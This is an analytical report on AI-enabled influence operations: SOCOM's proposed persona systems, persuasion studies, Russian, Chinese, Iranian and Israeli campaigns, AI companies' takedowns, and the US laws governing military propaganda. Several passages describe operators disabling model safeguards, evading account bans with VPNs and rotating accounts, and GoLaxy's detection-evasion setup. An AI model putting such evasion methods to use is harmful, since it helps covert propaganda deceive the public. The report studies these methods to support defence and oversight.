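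Eight weeks of secret argument shifted people's opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's opinions vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, a roughly tenfold difference.

The results on labels and warnings suggest a simple explanation for the hidden chatbot's weaker effect. Being open about an AI's purpose seems to make little difference in itself, but a conversation about a policy guarantees that the policy gets discussed. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails might go weeks without mentioning economic policy, and when the subject did come up, the hidden chatbot had to fit its argument into an answer to some other question. If the number of claims drives persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, most of these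 users probably saw too few claims to be persuaded much.

So the two experiments are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades people who give it their full attention for a quarter of an hour. Velez and colleagues measured its effect when people gave it only as much attention as they chose, which is closer to how an influence operation works. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

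Unlike the study's chatbot, which talked privately with one person, a SOCOM persona could raise the subject at any time, and other personas could join in to make its view seem popular. But people were already using the chatbot for their own purposes, while they would have little reason to listen to a stranger in a comment thread. The one-point result is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't predict how much a swarm of personas would change minds.

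Better evidence is scarce partly because collecting it requires deceiving people. In an earlier experiment, undisclosed AI accounts debated users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The researchers stopped it after a backlash over its ethics. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the tactics those accounts used, but a discontinued experiment is a poor basis for estimating effects. Governments that run covert campaigns don't need approval from a university ethics board, so the best data may be secret.

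### What happened in real campaigns

The best-documented case is DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little more than the name of the source. Then they used GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. They also used AI to score possible stories for importance.

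Output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had dipped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline, which makes the figure more cautious. The site also covered a wider range of topics, with more on crime, guns and international news. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the website equally credible. Something else may have changed at the operation in the same month, but the study is good evidence that AI let the operators publish more without making the articles less persuasive.

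The AI articles may not have changed many minds. They mostly served to make the site look like a working newspaper. The operation's successes were a small number of invented stories, above all one claiming that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. That story spread because well-known people passed it on, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress.

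OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can see how propagandists use its products. In May 2024 it reported on Iranian, Chinese and Russian attempts to use them in covert campaigns and found that none had been particularly successful, according to The Intercept.

By October 2026 OpenAI had found a more capable operation. Hindustan Times reports that people writing in Persian had used ChatGPT to revise articles, draft pitches to editors and write social media comments. They invented seven journalists, and about a dozen real publications ran roughly 100 of their articles, many of them critical of the American war on Iran. One of the publications, Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI could not establish who was behind the operation but thought it looked like a commercial firm working for hire.

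Placing articles in existing publications is a sensible way to reach people, and a clear advance on what OpenAI described in 2024. But not everyone who follows a publication reads a given article, and nobody has shown that the articles changed opinions. OpenAI can see what its users type, but much less of what happens afterwards.

Foreign campaigns targeted the American midterm elections in November 2026 but seem to have achieved little. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports in *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles, according to Graphika. Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, published more than 150,000 posts in a campaign that also targeted Israeli and French elections. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University, told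 CNA that a campaign must first reach people and that most small operations probably fail to do so, although they can do better if influencers or politicians share their material.

Even campaigns that contact people openly draw few of them into conversation, so persuasive conversations can still have little effect on average. Vector Political, an American firm that works for Democrats, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million AI-powered text messages and had over 35,000 conversations as a result, or about 1.2%. If each conversation had moved the voter by 12.9 points, the immediate effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their follow-up group, the average shift across everyone who received a text would be 0.15 points. At the 1.9 points that remained months later, it would be about 0.02. The firm still had more conversations than a few canvassers could manage.

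*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts experiments with real events and concludes that study results have not translated into real-world persuasion. This fairly describes the public record, but it is weaker proof that nothing is happening, because an effective covert campaign would be hard to notice. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore made a similar point to CNA about the midterms, where some attempts may come to light only much later.

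### Is AI making propaganda stupider?

Emerson Brooking told The Intercept that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". He said that Russia had been using AI to automate its influence operations and that the programme was "not very good". He also pointed to past American online campaigns that failed to find an audience and became embarrassing once exposed.

Propaganda campaigns that used AI have rarely shown more influence than campaigns that didn't. The American accounts exposed in 2022 are weaker evidence about AI's effect, because they used it for little more than profile pictures. They are evidence that covert online propaganda often fails, with or without a language model.

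"Stupider" is partly right. DC Weekly's readers did not find the AI-assisted articles worse, but the operators published some of them with the model's own notes still attached, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". One article carried a notice that GPT-3 had written it, which helped the researchers date the switch to AI. American campaigns also used AI clumsily. CNA reports that many AI-generated advertisements in the midterms showed scenes too absurd to believe.

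A competent operator could prevent most of these careless mistakes with a simple check. The more basic problem is that AI makes text easier to produce, but a shortage of text seldom held these campaigns back. Entorno Diario's English and Spanish accounts posted similar material, but only the Spanish account reached many people, and someone most likely paid for those views.

Brooking's judgement also applies less well to a campaign that isn't trying to persuade. Wack and colleagues note that content can flood a conversation without anyone finding it credible. SOCOM probably means something like this by "suppress dissenting arguments", so the relevant experiments would measure how many people still come across an argument, rather than how many change their opinions. Flooding may also do harm that a poll on a single issue would miss. Brandt warned that an internet full of AI information warfare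 would make people more doubtful that objective truth exists. People who stop believing what they read online will presumably stop believing American messages too.

### Measuring an effect abroad

SOCOM has trouble telling whether its campaigns work. In a problem statement for outside teams, it admits that there are "limited methods" for judging what people in an area think and how they react to military objectives. The office that oversees its information operations wanted automated tools to help. Likes, shares and upvotes are easy to identify, SOCOM explains, but it is hard to trace how contact with the military changes people's beliefs, and harder still how those beliefs change their physical behavior. Online platforms restrict the data that anyone can collect, and surveys are "powerful, but time-bound" and may be too narrow.

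The likely effects are small, which makes this worse. Suppose a command polls a country before and after a campaign, with different people each time and opinion split about evenly. It would need to question about 39,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point by the usual statistical standard. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 could easily miss a shift of 5 points. Academic researchers can use fewer people in experiments because they question the same people before and after, and choose at random who sees the message.

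Even a perfect poll would not show why opinion changed. If anger about the fuel rumour fades after two weeks, the replies may have worked, or the ship may have left. The radio messages in Guatemala raised the same problem. A command could better measure the effect by advertising first in randomly chosen districts and comparing them with districts that have not yet received the advertisements. This is feasible for paid advertisements, which platforms can direct to particular places. It is much harder for personas, because people in every district can read the same comment thread.

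People who live under an armed group or a repressive government may also give pollsters whatever answer seems safe. A campaign can then appear to fail because respondents are afraid, or appear to succeed because they suspect who is running the poll. Evaluators may be tempted to use views and likes instead, because these always provide a figure. Simulated audiences do too, but they have the faults already described.

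### From paid volunteers to foreign audiences

Nearly all the people in these experiments lived in rich democracies, and most were American or British. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* gives some reasons for caution even about voters in those countries: the participants volunteered, they knew they were in an experiment, and nobody measured how they voted. The people who talked to the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study earned about £12 an hour and were all fluent in English.

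Some of the differences could make foreign audiences easier to persuade. The election chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States, where voters had already heard a lot about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. An audience that has heard little about an issue such as a Chinese port contract might therefore change its views more than Britons did on policies they had argued about for years.

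Other differences look more serious, and they suggest that AI propaganda would persuade less in practice than in the study. If AI persuades by supplying facts quickly, it should do worse in languages and places that its training data barely covers. The volunteers also had no particular reason to suspect their partner, whereas people in a country with a history of American intervention may suspect any stranger who defends the United States. And Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations between strangers, so their results don't show that an AI could be more persuasive than a cousin, an imam or a union leader whom the listener already trusts.

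The stakes are also far higher in military work than in any of these experiments. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study gave up at most a £1 bonus. Commanders may want someone to inform on smugglers, leave a militia or surrender, any of which could get that person killed.

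## Do rivals' campaigns justify an American system?

The usual argument for an American system is that rivals already have something like it. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that necessity is driving the work. He said China and Russia were running "AI-enabled, at-scale malign influence efforts", that Chinese state-linked groups had designed AI systems for "public opinion warfare", and that countering these efforts "likely requires AI at-scale responses".

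Suppose a rival's software posts 10,000 comments a day blaming the American warship for the oil in the harbour. A press officer and two translators might answer 50 of them. Readers who see one side repeated everywhere may conclude that the whole town believes it, and they may make up their minds before the Navy has tested the water.

A paper from SOCOM's own Joint Special Operations University, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), argues that special operations forces must build AI into their doctrine and strategy to achieve "cognitive superiority" over Russia and China. This goal is more ambitious than countering campaigns, which Marcellino spoke of, because a command could pursue superiority even if nobody were attacking it. One of the paper's examples is "deepfake counter-messaging", which could mean either rebutting deepfakes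 or using them to rebut other messages.

The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026) makes a related complaint that the United States treats competition as peacetime and so "cedes information initiative to adversaries who operate on a wartime footing". It also criticises Western governments for measuring what they did instead of whether it worked, which is a problem for a system designed to increase the number of messages.

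In August 2026, SOCOM's commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and makes a large conflict more likely, according to Tucker (2026). RBC-Ukraine, a news agency that summarised Tucker's article, reports that pranksters had used AI to target Bradley's headquarters. He worried that fakes could cast doubt on any data, and that hostile agents could secretly alter information in military databases.

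These are good reasons to invest in verification and computer security, but weaker reasons to build a system that argues with strangers online. Such a system wouldn't help an officer decide whether a voice on the phone is real, and if it used fake personas, it would add to the problem Bradley described.

### What the GoLaxy files show

The best-documented Chinese example is GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of a software laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026). By 2009 it was selling software for monitoring public opinion to Chinese officials and companies. The Intercept describes GoLaxy as software from a firm called Beijing Thinker that originally played the board game Go, but that appears to be a different product with the same name.

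In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technology official now at Vanderbilt University, a link to a set of PDFs in Mandarin. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that Goldstein pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were, then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin. The 399 pages appeared to be GoLaxy's internal documents. They included dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress, and plans for AI personas tailored to individual people.

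The files are good evidence that GoLaxy collected data on Americans, because they contain the names and photographs. They also show fairly well what the company wanted to build. They are weaker evidence of what it had achieved and who it had worked for, because a firm that sells to security agencies has a strong incentive to exaggerate its skills and connections in its own papers.

Benson and Goldstein have not always distinguished between these things. In an August 2025 essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) are more careful about the firm's clients, writing only that it "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and military institutions. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controls GoLaxy.

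GoLaxy denied the New York Times' account. But while the newspaper was seeking comment, Goldstein and Benson saw pages disappear from the company's website, including a section on its government relationships. Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. The company is therefore probably connected to the Chinese state, even if the details come from the company itself.

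Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, has also studied the files. It interprets them as describing a system for watching Taiwanese politicians, tracking opinion during elections and running campaigns to divide Taiwanese society, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing, and GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook. The company gave up on bulk automation because Western platforms had become good at spotting coordinated accounts. It instead had each persona post from one device, with a stable internet address and in one time zone, which is harder to detect but slower to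 expand.

Marcellino said that Chinese groups had designed systems to work at scale. The files support that, but they don't show one working at scale against a foreign public. They also show that ordinary platform enforcement had already made the work slower and more expensive.

Ohlberg also cautions against treating GoLaxy as unique. It belongs to a large Chinese industry that sells opinion monitoring and comment management to universities, courts, hospitals and local governments. Most of that business is within China, where the clients can also rely on censorship, which is generally unavailable to them abroad.

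### Campaigns run by agents

The New York Times published stronger evidence of automation on 18 September 2026 in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). American officials and security researchers told the newspaper that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse.

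The officials called this one of the first times that such agents had handled every stage of a campaign. A longer version of the article, ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to those countries' governments and the two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and attacked the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, far more than most of the American fake accounts exposed in 2022 ever had, but a follower count doesn't show how many followers were real or whether any changed their minds.

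Much of this account depends on anonymous officials. Meta had independently reported something similar in August. It described AI as part of automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", and mentioned Iranian and Israeli campaigns but gave few details. The New York Times' sources also called the campaigns crude, which may explain why Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still wrote in October that they saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale.

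IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, disputes the whole description. Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the Tel Aviv firm in 2023. An American security official said IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts that joined online discussions of Israel's autumn election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, confirmed that it had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek but denied running an influence campaign. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* quotes him as saying the work was for "defensive research and testing", to learn how people could misuse poorly protected models and how to detect such misuse. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Sellek said the company had bought about 10,000 accounts and run about 1,000, and that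 the model chose the topics and wrote the posts itself. He conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms.

Posting on both sides fits Sellek's explanation better than it fits a campaign for a paying client, though an operator who wanted people to quarrel more would do the same. The purpose made little difference to the Israeli voters who got replies from invented people. Meta called the activity an apparent attempt to create coordinated fake accounts on several platforms, and said its automatic systems had removed most of them.

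If Sellek's figures are right, a young private company ran a thousand personas with a free model and some purchased accounts. Such campaigns are therefore possible for small firms, which are hard for a military command to deter or answer.

### Iranian planners and their chatbot

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail on Iran. The company makes the Claude models and can read users' requests. It banned three accounts that it linked to Iranian state propaganda bodies: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a branch of the Islamic Propaganda Office in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users got around Anthropic's block on Iran with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location.

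These users used Claude more as office staff than as an autonomous propagandist. It wrote operating manuals, campaign plans, fake identities and lists of targets, and turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages. The users hoped to expand to 20 languages. One user described the role of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director". During Iran's war with the United States and Israel, one network falsely attributed claims to Western research institutions, including Marcellino's employer, RAND.

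Anthropic rated the operation three on a six-point scale of reach, because its material appeared on several platforms. Anthropic describes in most detail how the material spread to Persian speakers in Iran on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service. This is evidence of ambition and better organisation, but not of much success with foreign audiences.

The same report covers eight other influence operations, and most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone responded. The widest reach came through state media, including FM radio and television. Anthropic also linked one campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which is a close American partner rather than a rival.

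Anthropic's evidence has a built-in bias. The company often catches operations while they are still preparing, which partly explains their small audiences, and it can't see campaigns that run on downloaded models. The agents in the New York Times article would not have appeared in its data.

### The same software for attack and defence

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejects the idea that an American system would be purely defensive. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", so the military could use the technology "precisely in the same way that adversaries do". In the harbour, the operators of software that finds a false rumour and buries it in replies would only have to change its instructions to do the same to a true report of a fuel leak.

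*USSOCOM racing against adversaries to weaponize commercial technology* (Taylor, 2026) describes the same overlap at a trade show in May. Bradley warned the audience that information had become "increasingly crowdsourced, exploitable", while on the show floor the company Zignal AI offered to collect public posts and news for SOCOM's analysts. A rival's analysts can collect the same kind of material about American forces.

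A supporter could fairly reply that this is true of most military equipment, including rifles, and that armies control its use through orders, training and punishment. A defensive system may still be possible despite Khlaaf's point, but calling it defensive doesn't restrict how it is used. The limits have to come from rules about whom it may answer and what it may claim. SOCOM set no such limits in the published extracts.

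Andrew Lohn, a former director for emerging technology on the National Security Council, judges deception by whether it targets soldiers or civilians. He told The Intercept that he "would not be so concerned" if enemy soldiers wrongly expected a raid by helicopter on Wednesday morning when it was really coming by boat on Tuesday night. Armies have long used such tricks, and the lie no longer matters once the raid is over. But civilians use public information to decide whether to get vaccinated or whom to vote for, and a lie can keep affecting those decisions long after the campaign has ended.

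Most of SOCOM's influence requests fall on the civilian side of Lohn's line. Misleading a garrison about a boat does not require "comprehensive models of entire societies." The line is also hard to maintain in practice, because villagers can see a false post about a raid as easily as soldiers can, and a family might flee along the road that the troops actually plan to use. A closed radio channel or a fake signal aimed at military sensors would maintain the distinction much better than a social media persona.

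### What exposure costs

Jessica Brandt used to direct the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated American intelligence on foreign influence campaigns. In *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*, she argues that Washington should avoid covert influence campaigns aimed at public debate anywhere in the world. She writes that the United States is bad at them, that they weaken the belief in objective truth on which democracy depends, and that the damage to the country's reputation after exposure will probably outweigh any short-term gain.

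The argument depends on how likely exposure is. Brandt treats it as certain, which is a little too strong because nobody can count the campaigns that stayed secret. But the known record of keeping campaigns secret is bad, and more automation gives investigators more evidence to find, including thousands of accounts, their shared habits, and the occasional model-generated note left in the text.

The harm also extends beyond the campaign. A Filipino who has read about the Pentagon's posts against Chinese vaccines has good reason to doubt the next American health warning, even if it is accurate and openly attributed. The experiments described earlier suggest that most of the persuasive effect fades within months, but a scandal may last much longer. Rival governments can bring it up whenever someone accuses them of running fake accounts.

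Brandt's concern about truth is harder to test, and she offers it as a judgement, without measurements. If she is right, copying its rivals' campaigns would hurt the United States more than it hurts them, because an elected government needs voters who can agree on some facts, while a government that censors its critics can tolerate a public that believes nothing.

None of this rules out messages that the United States signs. An embassy could use a language model to draft accurate answers in Tagalog, have a person check them, and post them under its own name. The embassy would have little to lose from exposure. The system would still make mistakes, but readers would know the embassy was responsible.

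### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Marcellino is right that rivals are automating their propaganda. But SOCOM's system is justified only if AI replies would also do more good than other uses of the same money and staff. In his published remarks, he said only that the replies are "likely" necessary and didn't compare them with alternatives.

The Iranian accounts that posed as Americans are a good test of the case for an American system, because officials found them especially worrying. SOCOM could not have used its system to answer them, since law and policy generally bar the military from aiming propaganda at Americans. It could have targeted Iranians in return, but that would not have stopped the fake accounts from posting.

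Taiwan is a better case for the system because the audience is foreign. But Taiwan already has local groups, such as Doublethink Lab, that know the country well and can publish under their own names. If a fake persona run by the US were exposed in the same debate, Beijing could use it to dismiss honest critics as foreign agents.

A fake account also has no opinion to change, and a long argument under its post may attract more readers to it. Replies can help only the people reading the exchange, and only if they trust the replies more than the original post. If both sides automate, those readers may just see fake accounts arguing with each other.

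It is hard to see how deterrence, another possible justification, would work. IntelEye has no public for SOCOM to influence. China has one, but it controls its domestic platforms so tightly that American personas would struggle to get onto them.

The case for counter-messaging is stronger when nobody can remove a campaign or shame its operators into stopping. Iran's official accounts drew about 900 million views on X in the first fifty days of the 2026 war, more than thirty times the engagement of the previous fifty. Embassies posted jokes, and pro-Iranian producers made AI videos of a Lego-style Trump with his trousers on fire. Exposing the source doesn't help when an embassy posts under its own name. But Brandt doubts that rebuttals would work either, because "you can't fact-check a joke" and the format favours underdogs. Mass automated replies would probably give the Iranians more material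 to mock.

### Exposure, removal and open broadcasting

The most direct evidence supports removing accounts. Platform detection forced GoLaxy to slow down, and Meta removed most of IntelEye's accounts automatically. AI companies can act earlier. Anthropic has banned accounts, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company shut down.

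Determined operators come back, as did one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to keep producing fake news. Open models weaken the AI companies' part of the defence because, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the New York Times, nobody can switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer. But the agents still need accounts on Facebook or X to reach anyone, and the platforms can remove those accounts regardless of which model wrote the posts.

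Exposing a campaign takes few resources and can change behaviour, as the disappearance of GoLaxy's web pages suggests. Struan Stevenson, a former member of the European Parliament and a fierce opponent of Iran's government, argues in Townhall that propaganda "loses much of its power" once people know that Tehran is behind it. He gives no measurements, and a correction may never reach the people who saw the original. Still, he proposes exposure, better detection, fact-checking and sanctions, and does not ask for counter-propaganda.

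The military can also disrupt the operators. US Cyber Command reportedly took the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, offline for a few days around the 2018 midterm elections. Brandt recommends such operations, together with sanctions, to gain time and make campaigns harder for a rival to run, but she doesn't expect them to end the problem.

Open broadcasting is slower, but it can reach people who don't read comment threads. Anthropic found a Russian operation that used Claude to write daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station on 98.9 FM in the Central African Republic. The operation had a wider reach than any of the Iranian work. Another radio programme can answer it for listeners who are not online, whom an online persona can't reach. Brandt wants American-funded media to report honestly on both Iranian repression and America's own failings, because the freedom to criticise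 the government is part of what sets the United States apart.

The United States has been cutting back the organisations that did this work. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In March, President Trump ordered cuts that took most of Voice of America, the main government-funded international broadcaster, off the air, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August, the director of national intelligence announced plans to break up the centre that Brandt had led. Brandt lists rebuilding the overseas broadcasters among the most difficult tasks. RBC-Ukraine reports that changed priorities in Washington have also weakened monitoring at the US Agency for International Development.

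These cuts make an automated military system look more necessary, because fewer civilians are left to respond. They would also make such a system harder to run well. Before SOCOM could answer a foreign campaign, someone would have to distinguish the campaign's accounts from those of local people angry about the harbour.

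## Which laws and oversight apply?

SOCOM assured The Intercept that its online influence work follows American law and does not target Americans, and that people oversee its AI. The legal claim is easier to check because the main laws are public. They restrict propaganda aimed at Americans fairly tightly but give the military broad freedom abroad. SOCOM could probably build most of what it asked for without breaking them.

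### Propaganda at home

Congress added the basic ban, a single sentence, to the U.S. Code in 2009. *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* (section 2241a of title 10) bars the Defense Department from spending money on publicity or propaganda "within the United States" unless a law specifically authorises it.

A similar ban covers the whole government and its contractors. Congress has put a version of it in spending laws since 1951, according to Protect Democracy's *Propaganda Rider Two Pager* (2026). Breaking the ban can also violate the Antideficiency Act, which punishes officials for spending that Congress has not allowed, with penalties ranging from removal from office to criminal charges.

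Section 2241a doesn't define propaganda, so its meaning depends partly on past decisions by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In the 1980s, GAO found that a State Department office for public diplomacy on Latin America had broken a similar ban by promoting the Reagan administration's policy to Americans, partly through articles that hid the office's involvement. Hiding the government's role from an American audience is therefore likely to break the rule, though operations abroad are often designed to hide it.

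People who worry about domestic propaganda usually cite a different law, the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948. Congress wrote it for the State Department's information work abroad, and for decades the law kept that material from American audiences. In 2012 Congress relaxed the restriction and made explicit that it applies only to the State Department and the agency that runs Voice of America. The change did not free the Pentagon to propagandise Americans, contrary to a common claim online.

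Congress imposed a more specific ban on the military in December 2022. Section 398 of title 10, as it stood in the August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code, bars the Pentagon from paying for a clandestine MISO operation "designed to influence" political processes in the United States, American policies, the opinions of "United States persons", or media that American entities produce for those persons. In surveillance law, "United States persons" covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, along with many American companies and associations.

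The two bans leave a small gap. They might not cover a signed military message aimed at Americans living in Manila, because the message would not be clandestine and its purpose might not lie "within the United States". Pentagon policy could still forbid it.

### When messages cross the border

Both bans depend on the purpose of a message, so Americans can see propaganda aimed at foreigners without anyone having broken the law. Congress evidently expected this. Section 397 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires a senior Pentagon official to run a "rigorous risk management process" to limit, though not necessarily prevent, Americans' exposure to messages meant only for foreigners.

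Suppose SOCOM's system posts 500 replies in Spanish about an oil slick in a Colombian harbour. A nurse in Miami with family in the port reads them and changes her mind about the slick. The replies are legal if SOCOM meant them for Colombians, but illegal if an officer chose the wording partly to win over voters in Florida. An outsider could not tell which was the case from the posts, and the planning documents are normally secret.

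Articles written for Lebanon can also appear in an American's news search results, and Western researchers have already cited Al-Fassel. An operator can limit the spread by blocking American visitors or buying advertisements only in chosen countries, but replies in a public comment thread are much harder to contain.

The law is least settled on AI training data. Developers' software may collect the "source material" that SOCOM wants to publish, and an American chatbot may then repeat its claims to American users without naming the source. If nobody planned this, the bans probably do not apply. But an operator might deliberately write pages for that software to collect, as the people behind the Russian "Pravda" network apparently do. A lawyer could then argue that a chatbot's answers are media that an American company produces for Americans. Congress probably did not have this in mind, since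 it passed the clause less than a month after ChatGPT was released.

An agent that chooses its own audience could also end up influencing Americans, even though no officer designed the campaign to do so. If Cuban Americans respond faster than Cubans do, for example, the agent might gradually send them more of its messages. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a command would break section 398 by giving its software this freedom. The safer design would stop the agent from messaging any account that shows signs of belonging to an American, whatever the campaign's stated purpose.

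### Secret operations abroad

Congress has been far more permissive about foreign audiences. In section 1631 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, it affirmed that the defense secretary may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment to defend the United States, its allies and its "interests". The provision, which the U.S. Code reprints as a note to section 397, expressly includes operations away from any fighting and lists "influence" among their purposes.

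Shortly before the provision became law, the law professor Robert Chesney pointed out in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* (2019) that Congress had not specified how serious a threat to American interests has to be. A false rumour that makes a port hostile to the Navy could easily qualify.

The provision also settled who may run fake accounts, using a confusingly named distinction between clandestine and covert operations. Traditionally, a clandestine operation is meant to go unnoticed, while a covert operation may be noticed, but the government hides its role and can deny it. In this traditional sense, a fake account is covert rather than clandestine because anyone can read its posts.

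Covert action is normally the CIA's job. The president must approve it in a written document called a finding, and the government must report it to the intelligence committees of Congress. The law exempts "traditional military activities", and lawyers argued for years over what that covered until Congress declared in 2019 that it includes clandestine military operations in the information environment. Congress defined "clandestine" to include operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge, though Chesney thinks this was the wrong word for deniable work. The military can therefore run a persona without a presidential finding.

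The covert-action law forbids operations intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. When Congress moved the military's influence work out of that law, it also removed the work from this ban. Section 2241a still applied, but Congress took three more years to pass section 398, which is worded almost the same way as the covert-action ban.

Congress added that section 1631 neither expands nor limits the secretary's authority and does not authorise any particular operation. The section recognises a power that the Pentagon already claimed. Each campaign still needs approval under military rules. The defense secretary can tighten those rules, as the Pentagon did after reviewing the fake accounts exposed in 2022.

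Congress wrote the bans in sections 1631 and 398 to protect Americans, and they give foreign audiences very little protection. Neither section requires messages to be true. The campaign against China's vaccines began a few months after Congress passed section 1631, and lying to Filipinos about a vaccine would not in itself have violated either provision.

### What Congress must be told

At first, Congress required only quarterly briefings on significant operations, including all clandestine ones. Chesney thought that was too slow, because Congress already received notice of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Congress largely fixed the delay in December 2022 with section 398.

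The defense secretary must now notify the armed services and appropriations committees within 48 hours after a new MISO plan goes into effect or an existing plan changes in scope. The U.S. Code requires each notice to describe the plan's objectives, audience, tactics, staff, cost, expected duration and desired outcome. The Pentagon must also send the committees an annual report on all its plans within 90 days of the end of the fiscal year, and promptly tell them if someone leaks a clandestine operation.

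The notice covers a plan and not its individual messages, so one notice might cover every reply an AI system publishes under that plan. A system that publishes 10,000 replies a day could send 20,000 before the notice is due and around 900,000 between quarterly briefings. A committee could learn that SOCOM was using AI agents to calm people at a port without seeing any of the replies.

It is also unclear when an automated campaign changes in scope, because Section 398 does not define the term. If the agents start with dock workers and then move on to students, an officer could treat the students as a new audience, which the committees should be told about, or as part of the original plan. The Pentagon could avoid the problem by specifying the permitted audiences in the plan and treating any addition as a change in scope, but Congress has not required that.

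Buying or testing the software would not trigger a notice either, because nobody would have carried out a MISO plan. Congress would have to learn about the purchase through budget documents or its general oversight of the Pentagon.

The rules are less clear for websites such as Al-Fassel, which acknowledge government funding without mentioning the military. Under the 2019 definition, a clandestine operation is one the government intends to keep unnoticed or unacknowledged. The Pentagon could argue that these sites are not clandestine, which might put them outside the quarterly briefings and the ban on influencing Americans' opinions. The 48-hour notice would be harder to avoid because it applies to both signed and secret MISO plans.

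Congress has also tried to find out who does this work and whether it succeeds. In 2019 it told the Pentagon to choose an office to measure the effects of information operations, and required that office to be independent of the people who run them. In 2022 it ordered an inventory of every part of the department that conducts online influence operations.

### The 2026 and 2027 defence acts

The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep a database of all commercial vendors involved in clandestine military operations, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). In its summary of the House version, the House Armed Services Committee described the purpose as assessing risk and preventing vendors' activities from interfering with one another. The database should make it easier to see which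 firms run secret websites and accounts for several commands at once, but it does not govern what those firms publish.

The same act has a subtitle on artificial intelligence, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes. It is among the act's provisions on cyberspace, separate from the laws on MISO.

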